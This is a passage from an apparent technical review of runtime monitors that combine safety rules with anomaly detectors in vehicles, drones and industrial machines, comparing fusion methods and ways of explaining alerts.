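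Some limits, such as legal speed limits, should not come from data at all, and people need to review the ones that do.

*A Link Between Anomaly Detection and Runtime Verification* (Heermann, 2025) joins rules and anomaly detection without learning from faults. The method uses a dynamical model, a set of equations that describe how a system changes over time. If a car travelling at 20 m/s is braking at between 3 and 5 m/s², its speed a tenth of a second later should be between 19.5 and 19.7 m/s, so a reading of 19.9 m/s violates the specification and is also an anomaly. One version of the method searches for any permitted combination of uncertainties that would explain the new reading. A faster but slightly less exact version substitutes the readings directly into inequalities. Neither would detect a faint propeller vibration unless the equations included it.

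### Using a rule to train a network

A neural network learns by adjusting itself to reduce a loss, which normally measures how far its predictions are from the labels. Zhou and colleagues added a penalty for disagreeing with the rules:

total loss = ordinary loss + *w* × |prediction − rule result|

The rule result is 1 if any rule predicts a hazard and 0 otherwise, and *w* sets the strength of the penalty. With *w* set to 1, a network output of 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.8 when a rule predicts a hazard.

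In the driving experiment, the penalty lowered the F1 scores of both networks. This is probably because it used the untuned rules, which wrongly flagged 29% of safe samples, so training pushed the networks towards the same mistakes. The penalty might have worked better with the learned limits.

In one of the two insulin simulators, where the untuned rules were much more accurate, the penalty raised the simple network's F1 score from 0.71 to 0.82, but even there it lowered the LSTM's from 0.95 to 0.90. A penalty may therefore help a weak network learn something that a stronger one can learn from the data.

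The finished monitor contains only the trained network and no longer evaluates the rules, so it may not raise an alarm when the car breaks one. A training penalty is therefore unsuitable as the only protection for a mandatory rule.

### Plausibility checks as inputs

Most of the evidence on feeding rule results into a learned model comes from research on connected vehicles, which broadcast their position and speed to nearby vehicles. A digital signature shows that a message came from a registered vehicle, but not that its contents are true. A false report of a stationary car on a motorway could make an approaching vehicle brake hard. Receivers can look for false reports with plausibility checks, which are safety rules applied to messages.

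Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018), in *VeReMi*, created a public dataset for comparing these checks. It contains 225 simulations of traffic in Luxembourg, with five ways of reporting a false position. They found that different checks catch different attacks:

- A range check rejects positions too far away for the radio signal to have reached the receiver. It worked well when attackers sent a fixed or random position, but had trouble when they shifted their real position by a few hundred metres.
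- A speed check compares the claimed speed with the distance moved between messages. It worked surprisingly well when the shift changed randomly with each message, but poorly when the shift was constant, because the vehicle's movement then looked normal.
- A minimum-movement check was good at catching vehicles that falsely appeared to be stationary, but bad at catching most others.

The researchers ran the checks in Maat, a software framework that they were developing to run many checks at once and combine their results. The 2018 paper tested the checks separately and left the combining for later. Maat uses subjective logic, in which each check gives three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the message is true (*b*), disbelief (*d*) and uncertainty (*u*). One formula for combining two checks is:

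*b* = (*b*₁*u*₂ + *b*₂*u*₁) / *k*, *d* = (*d*₁*u*₂ + *d*₂*u*₁) / *k*, *u* = *u*₁*u*₂ / *k*, where *k* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ − *u*₁*u*₂

Suppose a claimed position is near the edge of radio range, so the range check assigns 0.2 to belief, 0.2 to disbelief and 0.6 to uncertainty. Another check finds that most nearby vehicles have not heard from the sender, and assigns 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The combined result is about 0.15, 0.68 and 0.18. Splitting the remaining uncertainty evenly between belief and disbelief gives a 24% probability that the position is true. The range check has little influence on this result because it is so uncertain.

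In *Enhanced Position Verification for VANETs using Subjective Logic*, Van der Heijden, Al-Momani and colleagues (2017) explain that this method offers little if the checks produce only yes or no. Combining two certain results adds nothing if they agree and gives 50% if they conflict. The researchers therefore redesigned a range check and a neighbour check to report uncertainty. In a simulated test with one attacker, the combination had slightly fewer misses and false positives than the basic range check. The formula does not need labelled attacks, but the researchers used simulated ones to choose the thresholds.

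*Self-reliant misbehavior detection in V2X networks* (So, 2019) describes a 2018 method that learns how to combine the checks. It condenses each encounter between a sender and a receiver into six numbers. Two come from plausibility checks, and the other four come from comparing the sender's claimed speeds with its claimed positions.

One of the two checks scores each claimed position by how much acceleration it would require. Suppose a vehicle 100 metres along a road reports a speed of 20 metres per second. Given the typical accelerations that So measured, its position one second later should be between 115.3 and 125.2 metres with 95% confidence, and between 112.8 and 127.7 metres with 99% confidence. A claim of 126 metres scores 1 because it is outside only the 95% range, and a claim of 130 metres scores 2 because it is outside both. The check does the same for the other coordinate, adds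 the two scores, and keeps the highest total from the encounter. The second check looks for vehicles that report movement but finish where they started.

So gave the six numbers to two classifiers, both trained on labelled attacks. The table compares the separate checks with one of these classifiers, which labels each encounter according to the most similar encounters in the training data. Each cell gives precision, then recall:

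| False position | Acceleration check | Movement check | Classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed position | 70%, 80% | 72%, 99% | 95%, 83% |
| Constant shift | 26%, 12% | 27%, 14% | 56%, 19% |
| Random position | 75%, 88% | 26%, 12% | 95%, 84% |
| Random shift | 73%, 88% | 24%, 12% | 96%, 83% |
| Pretends to stop | 51%, 60% | 45%, 58% | 71%, 43% |

The classifier had higher precision than either check on every attack, but lower recall than the better check on four of the five. For the fixed-position attack, the movement check caught 99% of the attackers and the classifier caught 83%, even though the movement check was one of its inputs. But the classifier produced about a ninth as many false positives.

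Neither check was useful against the constant shift. The published figures imply that about 26% of the encounters in this test involved an attacker, so a precision of 26% or 27% is no better than guessing. The classifier did better but still missed four-fifths of the attackers.

Improving the measurements may help more than improving the classifier. *Physical Layer Plausibility Checks* (So, Petit and Starobinski) used the strength of the radio signal, which generally weakens with distance, to test whether a claimed position was believable. Its best check had a recall of 84% and a precision of 96% over several types of attack in VeReMi, far better than the earlier classifiers, although the check was designed by hand.

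Labels are easy to get in this research because the simulator records every vehicle's true position. A later version of VeReMi has 19 types of attack, and *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) labels its messages by comparing the transmitted values with the true ones, but a car on a real road has no such record. So's classifiers also work on whole encounters, whereas a runtime monitor has to decide before the encounter is over.

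A car's monitor could use the same approach by feeding a model both the robustness value of a following-distance rule and an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The shuttle monitor mentioned earlier would do something similar, but its combined score is untested.

### Finding the fault that explains the tests

A diagnostic graph links each test to the faults that could make it fail. The monitor runs the tests and then looks for a set of faults that explains the results. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) gives the example of a car that makes one list of obstacles from lidar and another from a camera, and then fuses the two. One test compares the lidar list with the camera list, and the other compares the camera list with the fused list.

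Suppose both tests fail. If a test fails whenever at least one of its lists is wrong, five explanations are possible: the camera alone, the camera and lidar, the camera and fusion, the lidar and fusion, or all three. The camera alone is the simplest. Applying the same reasoning to the other results gives:

| Lidar and camera agree | Camera and fusion agree | Simplest explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
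| Yes | Yes | No fault |
| No | Yes | Lidar |
| Yes | No | Fusion |
| No | No | Camera |

This version needs no labelled faults, but like the model-car monitor, it can't detect an obstacle that the lidar and camera both miss.

A probabilistic version allows for test errors by weighing each explanation by how common the faults are and how often each test misses a fault or raises a false alarm. Suppose a fault is present 1% of the time, and a test fails 90% of the time when the fault is present and 5% of the time when it is absent. If that test fails, the probability of a fault is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%, so the monitor treats the failure as a false alarm unless other tests support it. Antonante and colleagues learned these probabilities from labelled faults, so this version is supervised.

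They tested both versions on Baidu's Apollo software in a simulated car with lidar, a camera and radar. Eighteen tests compared the sensors' obstacle lists with each other and with the fused list, checking for missing or false obstacles, position errors above 2.5 metres and wrong object types. The simulations included a hidden pedestrian, an overturned truck and two turkeys.

| Method | Correct about each possible fault | Correct about whether any fault exists |
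| --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilistic graph | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Simplest explanation | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Blame the less reliable source | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Blame everything a failed test covers | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The probabilistic graph was the best at identifying faults, but a simple rule that always attributes the fault to the less reliable source did almost as well, with a difference equivalent to 24 of 2,640 decisions. The paper reports an accuracy of 96.7% for the graph, but this covers only faults in the obstacle lists, not faults in the modules that produce them. Faults in the lists were rare enough that a monitor that never reported one would have been about 92.6% accurate. The graph caught 67% of them, with a precision of 85%.

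The graph was worse at detecting whether anything was wrong than an OR merge of all 18 tests, which reports a fault whenever any test fails. The graph sometimes classified a correct warning as a false alarm. A designer could therefore use an OR merge to raise the alert and a graph to suggest which component is at fault.

In a separate simulation, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not. The graph correctly identified the camera as faulty 7.19 seconds before the collision, and the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The alarm then stopped briefly because the deer had left the radar's field of view and the camera and lidar both showed nothing there. If a monitor had cancelled its response when the alarm stopped, the car could still have hit the deer.

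All 18 tests compared obstacle lists, so the experiment did not combine safety rules with an unsupervised detector. But the graph could include both because, as Antonante and colleagues explain, a test can be a temporal-logic rule or a detector that measures how unfamiliar an input is.

### Comparing early and late joining

| Method | Fault labels needed | Does a broken rule always trigger an alert? | Can the alert name its source? | Can engineers test the parts separately? |
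| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OR merge of finished flags | No | Yes | Yes, the rule or the detector | Yes |
| Rules with learned limits | Yes, for the best results | Yes, at the learned limit | Yes, the rule | Yes |
| Rule penalty in training | Yes | No | No | No, only the finished network |
| Subjective logic | No, but useful for tuning | No, other checks can outweigh it | Partly, from each check's numbers | Yes |
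| Rule results as classifier inputs | Yes | No | Not directly | The checks, but the classifier depends on them |
| Graph, simplest explanation | No | Yes, if the rule is one of its tests | Yes, a suspected component | Yes, but the links need testing too |
| Graph, probabilistic | Yes | No, it may assume a false alarm | Yes, a probable component | Yes, but the probabilities need testing too |

Early joining also makes a monitor harder to update. If a rule feeds a classifier, changing the rule alters the classifier's inputs, so engineers may have to retrain the classifier and repeat every test. With an OR merge, they only need to retest the changed rule and measure the merged false positive rate again.

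The evidence that early joining detects more is weak. Neither So nor Zhou and colleagues compared their methods with an OR merge of the same checks at the same false positive rate. Antonante and colleagues compared their graph with an OR merge, but without matching false positive rates, and the OR merge was better at detecting that a fault existed.

A designer with enough labelled faults can still use a classifier without giving up the guarantee. The monitor can send each mandatory rule's result to the classifier and also let that rule trigger an alert by itself. In So's test with fixed positions, this would have kept the movement check's 99% recall, but also all of its false positives.

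## What can the alert say about its cause?

An alert can state up to three things: which check fired, which signals made it fire, and what caused the fault. If a drone takes three seconds to respond to a command, it breaks RADD's two-second limit, and the alert can name the rule and give the measured delay. The cause is still unknown. Tan and colleagues mention radio interference, buildings and trees as possible reasons for delays on long flights, and a fault in the drone could have the same effect.

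When RADD's five-detector vote flags a reading, the operator learns only that the models classified it as anomalous, not which signals were unusual. In the simulated test with weakened actuators, about 59% of the flagged readings came with only this message.

A violated rule can also leave doubt about which signal is wrong. If a rule links the barometer status to a throttle range, a violation shows that the two values are inconsistent, but either one could be false.

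### Three sample alerts

These alerts show what a monitor like RADD could display in each of the three cases that trigger one. The barometer rule and the roll reading come from RADD's tests, and the other details are invented:

| | Both checks fire | Only a rule fires | Only the detector fires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | Roll range during mission | Barometer status | No rule broken |
| Measured value | 3.14 radians | 0 | None |
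| Limit | −0.5 to 0.5 radians | Must be 1 | None |
| Duration | 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Detector score | 4 of 5 votes | 1 of 5 votes | 4 of 5 votes |
| Leading signals | Roll | Barometer status | Unknown |
| Confidence | 45 of 50 similar alerts were real faults | 28 of 30 were real | 6 of 40 were real |
| Possible causes | Drone upside down, or false roll reading | Broken barometer, or false status in the log | Weak actuator, wind or unfamiliar route |

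The last row only lists possibilities, but another signal can sometimes narrow them down. A drone that is really upside down loses height quickly, so a steady altitude suggests that the roll reading is false. The first alert could therefore include the altitude, as long as the display makes clear that altitude did not trigger the alert.

The confidence row uses counts from engineers' reviews of earlier alerts. The number of votes is a poor substitute, because four votes out of five do not mean an 80% probability of a fault. One of the votes may come from the local outlier factor, which flagged most healthy readings too. A new monitor has no reviewed alerts, and its display should show that instead of a made-up percentage.

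### What RADD's user study tested

Tan and colleagues tested whether people could tell what was wrong with a drone from the rules it had broken. They recruited 20 computer science undergraduates with varying experience of drones and data analysis. They briefed the students on drones, missions and the logged signals, but showed them no examples of anomalies. The students then interpreted faulty simulated missions, both with the RADD rules that the drone had broken and with the raw data alone.

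The 20 students each used both the rules and the raw data. On a scale where 7 was the easiest, they gave the rules an average of 6.6 and the raw data 3.2. Eighteen identified the anomaly with the rules and three with the raw data, so at least 15 succeeded only with the rules.

That difference is much too large to be chance, but raw data is a weak baseline. A message that the barometer status should be 1 almost reveals the answer, while the fault logs have up to several hundred rows of numbers. A chart with the unusual values highlighted would have been a fairer comparison.

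The study did not test detector-only alerts. With such an alert, a student would have had the raw data, the time of the flag and a message that something was anomalous. The message would have added little, because the students already knew that the missions contained anomalies. People's results with RADD's detector-only alerts may therefore be closer to the 3 out of 20 for raw data than to the 18 out of 20 for rules.

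To identify the anomaly, the students also had to describe what was unusual about the drone's behaviour, which is the second of the three statements. They did not have to find the cause or choose a response.

### Error per signal

Several methods can show which signals contributed to a detector's flag. Such an explanation is faithful if the signals it names caused the flag. Engineers can test this by replacing those signals with normal values and checking whether the flag disappears. Researchers measure appeal, a separate property, by asking people how clear or convincing they find an explanation.

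The simplest way to explain an autoencoder's alert is to list the reconstruction error of each signal instead of only the total. Kim and Jeong (2026) report in *X-SPUR* that an earlier detector, X-CANIDS, ranks the signals on a car's internal network this way.

In the earlier example with two wheel speeds, the rear wheel partially locked, so the input was (20, 10) and the autoencoder's output was (15, 15). Both signals have an error of 5, so the list ranks the healthy front wheel and the locked rear wheel equally. Replacing values does not distinguish them either, because the error falls to zero whether engineers change the rear speed to 20 or the front speed to 10. An explanation that names both signals is faithful, since both contributed to the flag, but it does not identify the wheel with the fault.

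Distance-based detectors have a similar problem. In the earlier drone example, reading C had a high forward speed and no tilt, and was equally far from the centres of the hovering and cruising groups. Its speed is wrong for hovering and its tilt is wrong for cruising, so an alert that named only one of them would depend on an arbitrary choice of group. "High speed without the usual tilt" would be a better description.

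### Field-level scores in X-SPUR

Kim and Jeong's own detector, X-SPUR, looks for attacks on the Ethernet network inside a car. It treats the traffic as text. A language model trained on normal traffic predicts each small piece of a message from the pieces before it. If the model gave a piece the probability *p*, its surprisal is:

surprisal = −ln *p*

A piece with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.69. In one attack, a flood of messages used port 60000, which never appeared in normal traffic. The port number had a surprisal of about 12, or a probability of about 6 in a million.

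X-SPUR scores a window of up to ten messages by averaging the surprisal of its most surprising 3% and 5% of pieces, so that hundreds of ordinary pieces don't dilute the effect of a single strange one. To explain a flag, it averages the surprisal within each field of a message, such as the port number or the length.

Kim and Jeong show examples from five kinds of attack on a test network. When an attacker replayed old messages, only the message contents stood out. Normal clock-synchronisation messages alternate between 60 and 90 bytes, so a flood of false 60-byte messages made the length field stand out. When an attacker injected video frames, no field stood out clearly, because the most affected field was a timestamp that is hard to predict even in normal traffic. X-SPUR missed 16% of the windows with this attack and at most 0.14% for each of the other four.

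The field scores also helped explain false alarms. Two video streams produced 61% of them, and the same unpredictable fields were responsible. Engineers could use this to improve the detector, which would be much harder with only a total score.

These explanations are likely to be fairly faithful because they use the same surprisal values as the detector. But before raising a flag, X-SPUR averages each window's score with those of its neighbours (63 windows in all) and compares the result with normal scores for the same type of traffic. It also flags unusually low scores. X-SPUR can therefore flag a window because of its neighbours or because the traffic was too predictable. The most surprising fields in that window would not explain either kind of flag.

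Kim and Jeong did not check whether replacing the named fields made the flags disappear, or test the explanations on users. They point out that a high surprisal shows a deviation from normal traffic, not necessarily an attack. A drone monitor that predicts the next readings, as DronLomaly does, could similarly rank its signals by prediction error, but the ranking would have the same limits.

### Shapley values and written diagnoses

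Another method measures how much a detector's score changes when parts of the data change. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TGTV*, applied it to recordings of real fixed-wing drone flights. Their detector learned from labelled faults, so it is not unsupervised, but the method works with any detector that produces a score.

They divide a four-second window into six segments. For each of the 64 possible subsets of segments, they keep that subset and replace the rest with data from other training windows. A segment's Shapley value is the change in the score when that segment is added, averaged over all the orders in which the segments could be added.

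An invented example with two segments shows the calculation:

| Original segments kept | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.1 |
| First only | 0.3 |
| Second only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The first segment raises the score by 0.2 if it comes first and by 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.3. The second raises it by 0.4 or 0.6, so its value is 0.5. The two values add up to the whole increase from 0.1 to 0.9. The system also estimates which five sensors contributed most to the important segments.

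This method measures the effect on the score directly, so it comes closer to testing faithfulness than a list of errors does. But the results depend on the replacement data, and Wang and colleagues used only two replacement windows.

A language model then turns the evidence into a written diagnosis. It receives the anomaly score, the links between sensors, the contributions of the segments and sensors, and the flight conditions, and has to cite the evidence for its conclusion by an identifier. Three people with backgrounds in drone flight control and fault diagnosis rated 30 diagnoses from this version and 30 from a language model without the evidence rules, on a scale of 1 to 5:

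| | Without evidence rules | With evidence rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readability | 3.67 | 4.67 |
| Support from evidence | 2.33 | 4.67 |
| Logical consistency | 2.00 | 4.50 |
| Usefulness for decisions | 2.17 | 4.33 |

The first column shows that fairly readable text can still be poorly supported. The second column shows that the better diagnoses matched the evidence they cited, but not that they found the right cause. The reported recall of 94% for diagnoses concerns only whether a flight was faulty. The recordings are labelled for engine, aileron, rudder and elevator faults, so the team could have checked whether the highlighted sensors pointed to the part that failed, but the paper reports no such test. Wang and colleagues describe the sensor links and contributions as associations that can help locate a fault.

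### Rules that imitate a detector

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates a complicated one. Engineers can train a surrogate made of readable rules to reproduce a detector's scores, then use those rules to explain the detector's flags. *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus* (Risca, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to four unsupervised detectors that monitored an industrial loom.

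The surrogate used the loom's electrical measurements to predict the detectors' combined score. Experts reviewed its rules, removed those that reflected known production changes, and refined the rest. Two rules remained:

- The current is above its 99.5th percentile and the voltage is below 85% of its median. The team interpreted this as a voltage collapse.
- The current is equally high, but the voltage is above that limit and the current's waveform is distorted.

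An alert reading "very high current and low voltage" is far more useful to an operator than one reading "four detectors report an anomaly". But the evidence comes from a single machine with three anomalous episodes. The team settled the first rule after the first episode and added the second rule after the second episode, so only the third episode tested the finished pair, and both rules fired. The second rule's distortion threshold is zero, so if some distortion is always present while the loom is running, the two rules together do little more than check for high current.

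Risca and colleagues compared the surrogate with the detectors by plotting their scores over time, but they do not report how often the two agreed, so it is unclear how faithful the surrogate is. If an expert removes a rule because it causes false alarms, the monitor may improve, but the remaining rules explain the original detectors less well, because those detectors still flag the same data. It would then be more accurate to treat the edited rules as new safety rules and test them as such.

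### Conditions in which perception fails

A detector-only alert could also describe the conditions in which a car's perception tends to make mistakes. The monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) learns these conditions from labelled mistakes, so it is not an unsupervised detector either.

The monitor's training data records the conditions for each image, such as weather, type of road, time of day and contrast, and whether perception made a mistake. The monitor groups similar conditions and represents each group by a typical example, called a prototype. One prototype in the paper is a city street in clear weather during the day, with an image contrast of 0.67, for which the monitor predicts no mistake. If new conditions don't match any group, the monitor creates another one.

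The groups are fuzzy, which means that conditions can belong to them to different degrees:

membership = 1 / (1 + *d*² / *s*²)

Here *d* is the distance from the prototype and *s* is the spread of the group. Conditions have a membership of 0.5 at a distance of *s* and 0.1 at 3*s*. The resulting rules have the form "if the conditions resemble this prototype, predict a mistake".

Engineers can also calculate how often perception fails in each group. Suppose it failed on 20 of the 400 images in a group, or 5%. The method adds a margin for sampling error, here 2.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a cautious engineer would assume a rate of up to 7.1%.

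The monitor's predictions come directly from the rules, so the rules are not a poor imitation of another model, as a surrogate can be. But they may still identify the wrong cause of a mistake. If most of the night images came from a camera with a dirty lens, the monitor might associate mistakes with darkness when the lens caused them.

Salvi and colleagues evaluated the monitor on recordings of real driving. To assess its interpretability, they used the groups to identify conditions in which perception was reliable. They also report that the monitor improved safety more than existing monitors did while still letting the car carry out its mission. That result is about the monitor's decisions and does not show whether an operator would respond better after reading its rules.

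### Using reasons to settle conflicts

Explanations can also help a car decide which of its subsystems to trust. Gilpin's MIT doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020), proposes a design called ADE in which each subsystem has its own monitor. The monitor checks the subsystem's output against rules and common-sense knowledge, then reports a judgement with its reasons. If the subsystems conflict, another program compares the monitors' reasons with a ranked list of priorities: passenger safety, how safe the passenger feels, comfort and efficiency. Gilpin implemented only the passenger safety priority.

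One test recreated the fatal Uber crash in Tempe in the CARLA simulator. The three monitors reached these conclusions:

| Subsystem | Finding | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vision | Labels changed between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Give vision less weight |
| Lidar | Large moving object | Avoid it |
| Steering, braking and power | Car moving fast in a straight line | Proceed |

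The second and third subsystems both passed their checks but recommended opposite actions, so counting flags would not have settled the conflict. ADE applied a rule that a passenger is unsafe if a large moving object is nearby. It therefore followed the lidar and recommended that the car veer and slow down, because the car was going too fast to stop suddenly.

This shows that the reasoning works on suitable inputs, but Gilpin set the changing labels and some of the lidar data by hand, because CARLA could not simulate a pedestrian with a bicycle. ADE also analysed the drive afterwards, so the test does not show whether ADE's advice would have prevented the crash.

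A second test used recordings of real driving from a public dataset, nuScenes. Gilpin scrambled half of the objects in each frame by changing their labels or sizes, then measured how well ADE found the errors:

| Method | Correct | False positives | Missed errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report every subsystem's errors | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always prefer one subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
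| Put safety first | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

The percentages are shares of all objects. Settling conflicts by priority helped, but real perception errors may be harder to find than random ones.

An explanation can be useful and still point to the wrong value. When Gilpin changed a pedestrian's label to "traffic cone", ADE correctly detected a problem but explained that the cone was too tall, when the error was in the label rather than the height. As with the two wheel speeds, the mismatch did not show which value to correct.

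A later paper, *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), describes the system's explanations as a debugging language. That description fits how they help engineers, who have time to check both values.

### Convincing explanations can be wrong

Gilpin also asked 100 people, recruited online, to rate 40 explanations from an individual monitor. The average rating was 3.94 on a scale from 1 ("not convincing") to 5 ("very convincing"). These ratings measured only how convincing the explanations were. In a separate test, the monitor misjudged 18 of 100 short descriptions.

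In one failure, the monitor accepted a description of a hamburger crossing the street because it concluded that a hamburger is an animal that can move on its own. This followed logically from a false fact in its knowledge base, which classified hamburgers as food and food as an animal. Most people would notice this mistake, but they would be less likely to notice a false fact about barometers or actuators.

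Gilpin cites Herman's warning that human ratings favour simple explanations and can lead researchers to build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. The thesis recommends letting users ask for more detail. An alert could begin with one sentence for the operator, such as "Unusual flight data for four seconds, no rule broken, cause unknown", and keep the measurements and detector votes one click away.

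### Changing a rule after repeated anomalies

If the same anomaly keeps happening, the rule may be wrong. Chen (2019) explored this in an MIT master's thesis, *Augmenting anomaly detection for autonomous vehicles with symbolic rules*, using a toy-sized car. Coloured cones stood for traffic lights, and the rules listed plausible colour changes. The car recorded any unexpected change as it drove through the course, and the system updated its rules when an anomaly was repeated.

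Gilpin's thesis describes a very similar experiment in more detail. The car drove through 15 sequences of cones three times each. In one sequence, red repeatedly appeared straight after green, which broke a rule. The system turned the recorded error into a new rule that allowed red to follow green. It created no new rules for errors that happened only once.

The system also rated the wording of each explanation as positive, neutral or negative, and rejected a new rule if its explanation was negative. Most explanations scored exactly neutral, so this check offered little protection.

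Repetition does not show why an anomaly happened. If the camera had missed a yellow cone on every lap, red would also have seemed to follow green, and the system would have learned a rule from its own perception fault. Gilpin gives the example of a car that often sees emergency vehicles drive through red lights and should not learn to do the same. Gilpin therefore calls for a person to verify new rules. That person needs the camera images from each anomaly as well as the written explanation, because the message would be "red appeared after green" whether or not there was a yellow cone.
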